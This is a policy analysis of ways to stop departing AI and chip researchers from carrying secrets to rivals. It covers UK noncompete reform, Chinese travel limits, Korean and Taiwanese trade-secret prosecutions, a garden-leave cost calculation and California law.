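In May 2023 the Conservative government promised to cap noncompetes at three months but never did. The Labour government's working paper of November 2025 considered a cap, a complete ban, a ban below a salary threshold, and a ban below a threshold with a three-month cap above it. Britain's competition authority supports banning noncompetes below a threshold and capping them above it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026). A ban below a threshold would do little for AI researchers on its own, because most of them earn too much to benefit.

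The paper also considers allowing noncompetes of up to six months at smaller companies but only three months at large ones. Some start-ups that now complain about restrictions could then impose longer ones than Google could.

On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses. Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, quotes him as saying that noncompetes had "gone too far" and would no longer be a barrier to hiring for "our most promising startups and scaling firms". Read literally, this could help a DeepMind researcher join a start-up but not OpenAI. Burnham didn't settle the scope or give a timetable in the speech. Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, says the government clearly intends to do something, but it isn't clear what.

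The autumn Budget gave employers little clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. In early November, *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) still described the proposals as upcoming. Financial lobby groups accept some reform but oppose a complete ban.

If Parliament bans only noncompetes, employers can lengthen notice periods and put people on garden leave instead. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that lawyers in London's financial district have already prepared alternatives. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will look at long notice periods too. Garden leave is still better for workers than an unpaid noncompete, and its cost gives employers a reason not to impose it on everyone.

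### Chinese travel limits

China's Labour Contract Law also allows employers to use noncompetes for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, for up to two years and with monthly compensation. The travel limits on AI researchers are a separate measure and apply to people who may have no plans to leave their jobs.

The first reports of travel restrictions concerned DeepSeek. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* appeared in March 2025, when DeepSeek had about 130 employees and its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 200. It was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered the restrictions, or how many of these employees they covered. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the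 United States.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) reports that the limits cover some founders, researchers and executives. China has long held the passports of academics and executives at state-owned companies, but extending such controls to private AI companies is new. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says that employers are asking senior researchers to surrender their passports and calls the restrictions informal. If they are informal, the people affected may have no written rule to challenge.

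All of this comes from unnamed sources, who did not say how widely the limits apply, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. It is also unclear whether the limits continue after someone resigns.

A travel limit can stop a DeepSeek researcher from taking a job in California but not from joining Alibaba, so it protects the country's knowledge more than any one company's. DeepSeek has also released model weights and published many of its methods, so the limits can protect only what it has kept secret. They may be hard on the people they cover, who can't freely visit relatives or attend conferences abroad. Chinese researchers working overseas may also be less willing to return if they think they won't be free to leave again.

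### Listed technologies in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan protect their chip industries by listing technologies they consider vital to the nation. Passing on a listed technology without permission can lead to much heavier punishment than an ordinary trade secret offence, and the duty of secrecy continues after the job ends.

In April 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced a 56-year-old former Samsung researcher surnamed Jeon to seven years in prison under South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* (Lee) reports that Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won developing the leaked memory-chip process. Investigators found that Jeon received 2.9 billion won over six years from the Chinese chipmaker CXMT,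 including a signing payment and stock options.

Another former Samsung employee, surnamed Kim, was sentenced to six years in prison over dealings with CXMT, but South Korea's Supreme Court sent his case back for retrial. Tech Economy says the earlier proceedings had not properly separated acquiring a secret from disclosing one. That distinction also mattered in xAI's suit against OpenAI.

South Korean courts also enforce noncompetes. A researcher who specialised in advanced memory at SK Hynix had agreed not to work for a competitor for two years. He left in 2022 and joined its American rival Micron. In early 2024, when the noncompete had less than five months left, a Seoul court ordered him to stop working there, with a penalty of 10 million won for each day he disobeyed.

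Taiwan's best-known case concerns TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. Chen Li-ming was an engineer there before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. In August 2023 he met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file about TSMC's 2-nanometre process on his work laptop, according to the court's account in Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*. TVBS News reports that the court found Chen had four times arranged for people to photograph confidential files and had once received files from another TSMC employee.

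TSMC's monitoring eventually detected unusual access by its engineers, and the company went to prosecutors on 8 July 2025, almost two years after that meeting. Closing Chen's account had not been enough, because he could ask people whose accounts still worked. Apple makes a similar allegation about Chang Liu and his friend Alyssa Peng.

Chen received ten years in prison in April 2026, and Taiwan's Supreme Court has since made the sentence final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Wu received three years, and two other TSMC employees received six years and two years. The court also fined Tokyo Electron about $4.8 million, according to Associated Press' *Former Worker at TSMC Supplier Sentenced to 10 Years in Trade Secrets Case* (2026), but suspended the penalty for three years. Two-thirds of the money was compensation for TSMC.

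Prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron because they held it responsible for supervising Chen, and investigators found that it had not made every effort to prevent the breach, according to the Taipei Times (2026). xAI's suit against OpenAI failed partly because xAI could not point to misconduct by OpenAI itself. A rule like Taiwan's would give new employers a much stronger reason to check what recruits bring with them and whom they still talk to. It would also make hiring from a competitor riskier for a company that intended no wrongdoing.

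Taiwan restricts some leavers even if they are not suspected of anything. People who have worked on listed technologies with substantial government funding need approval to visit mainland China, and this requirement continues for three years after they leave the work.

These laws suit chip manufacturing better than AI research. A chip process takes years to develop, consists of many documented steps and is useful only to a company with a suitable factory, so officials have time to identify and list it. They would not have time to do this for a short-lived AI insight. The Samsung and TSMC prosecutions also concerned leaked data and photographed files, not knowledge that employees remembered.

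### How many live secrets are outside

A rough calculation shows how much garden leave could do about remembered knowledge. Suppose 90 researchers leave an AI company each year, spread evenly over the year, and what each of them knows stays valuable for eight months. The people with live secrets at any time are those who stopped work within the past eight months:

90 × 8/12 = 60

If the company puts everyone on garden leave for six months, only people who stopped work between six and eight months ago still know something valuable and are free to use it at a rival:

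90 × 2/12 = 15

The other 45 are still on leave. More generally, if *L* people depart each year, their knowledge stays useful for *D* months and their leave lasts *G* months, the number free to use still-useful secrets at any given time is *L* × (*D* − *G*)/12, or zero if *G* is greater than *D*.

| Garden leave | Knowledge lasts 8 months | Knowledge lasts 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 180 |
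| 6 months | 15 | 135 |
| 12 months | 0 | 90 |

Six months of leave therefore cuts the number by three-quarters if the knowledge lasts eight months, but by only a quarter if it lasts two years. In the second case, even with a full year's leave, 90 people would be free to use what they know.

The figures are invented, and some of the assumptions exaggerate the problem, because not everyone who leaves knows an important secret or joins a competitor. If 60% went to direct rivals, as Zeki found at DeepMind, 60 would fall to 36 and 15 to 9. Other assumptions overstate the benefit of garden leave, because people may talk to friends at a rival while on leave, and colleagues who leave together can pool what they remember.

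The calculation also assumes that knowledge keeps its full value until a certain day and is worthless afterwards. If its value instead halves every eight months, it still has about 59% of its original value after six months of garden leave, so the leave reduces the total advantage available to rivals by only about 40%. To choose a sensible length of leave, a company would need to know which of its secrets lose value quickly, and few companies are likely to have measured this.

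### The costs

In this example, the company is paying 45 people to stay at home at any given time. Assuming each is paid £300,000 a year, this costs £13.5 million a year. A leading AI company could easily afford this, given what it pays to recruit senior researchers, but a start-up might not be able to.

The lost research probably harms everyone else more than it harms the old employer. For every year the policy operates, the world loses 45 years of skilled work, including work on safety. The old employer loses little of this work because most of these people would have left anyway, so it has little reason to consider the loss when setting the length of the leave.

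Six months is long enough for researchers to miss a generation of models. Their salary doesn't make up for the lost experience or the missed chance to join a new company while its founders are still assembling a team. They also lose some freedom to choose their work, although nobody has accused them of anything. Candidates who understand this may prefer an employer without such terms, or ask for more money. Lyon cites a survey in which 87% of scale-up bosses called noncompetes a barrier to hiring. The survey comes from a lobby group that wants reform, so it is better evidence that bosses object to noncompetes than of how much noncompetes hinder hiring.

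One possible benefit of noncompetes is more training. A 2019 study cited by the Department for Business and Trade found that average enforcement of noncompetes was associated with 14% more training in new skills than no enforcement. In Britain, the competition authority found that workers with noncompetes received only slightly more formal on-the-job training. An AI company might also share more with its researchers if it knew they couldn't join a rival the next week. Shorter leave for a few people would provide much of that benefit.

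Garden leave can also bring departures forward. A researcher who wants to start at a rival in January might otherwise resign in December, but with six months' leave they must resign in the summer. The employer loses several months of work, but the researcher's knowledge is older when they join the rival, and the employer has plenty of time to recover laptops and review past downloads. If a company announced stricter terms in advance, some people might resign before the terms took effect. Others might copy their notes before resigning, because they could forget the details during six months of leave.

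For these reasons, six months for all 90 leavers seems excessive. Three to six months is easier to defend for the few people who know the full recipe for an unreleased model, who could return to work sooner if the model comes out or a rival publishes the method.

### Could California employers use paid notice periods?

A California employer could probably offer a departing researcher paid leave, but would struggle to enforce it if the researcher changed their mind. Enforceability depends on whether the researcher is still employed. Steinmeyer and Rasnick (2021), in *Garden Leave Provisions in Employment Agreements*, distinguish true garden leave, which takes place during employment, from a paid noncompete, which begins after employment ends, though some people call both "garden leave". In California, Section 16600 voids paid noncompetes regardless of how much the employer pays.

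Employees on true garden leave still owe their employer a duty of loyalty, so they may not work for a competitor. But employees in California can normally quit at any time. If a contract required six months' notice and a researcher left after a week to join a rival, the company would have to ask a judge to bar a former employee from taking a job, which looks very much like trying to enforce a noncompete. The company also couldn't safely charge the researcher for leaving early, because section 16600 also invalidates penalties for joining a competitor, as CalChamber's *Noncompetition Agreements Generally Prohibited* explains.

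The employer's best argument relies on a California rule known mainly from the entertainment industry. If a written contract for special or unique services guarantees a minimum level of pay, the state's Civil Code lets judges stop the person from working for others during the contract. A company could try to use this rule against a star researcher on a fixed-term contract, but a court might not apply it to a period in which the researcher's only duty was not to work for rivals.

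Other US states are more accommodating. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, Illinois excludes garden leave clauses from its definition of a noncompete, and Massachusetts lets employers support a noncompete by paying at least half of the person's salary while it lasts. Steinmeyer and Rasnick wrote in the 2020 edition of their guide that American garden leave usually lasts 30 to 90 days and rarely more than six months, which is short by London standards.

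A voluntary version of garden leave carries less legal risk in California. The company could offer full salary and continued vesting of shares for up to six months to anyone who agreed to stay on its payroll and away from work. People could quit at any time, losing only future pay and keeping the shares they had already earned. This might appeal to someone who wanted a rest or had not yet chosen a new job. It would do little to hold a researcher whom a rival wanted immediately, because the rival could offer more.
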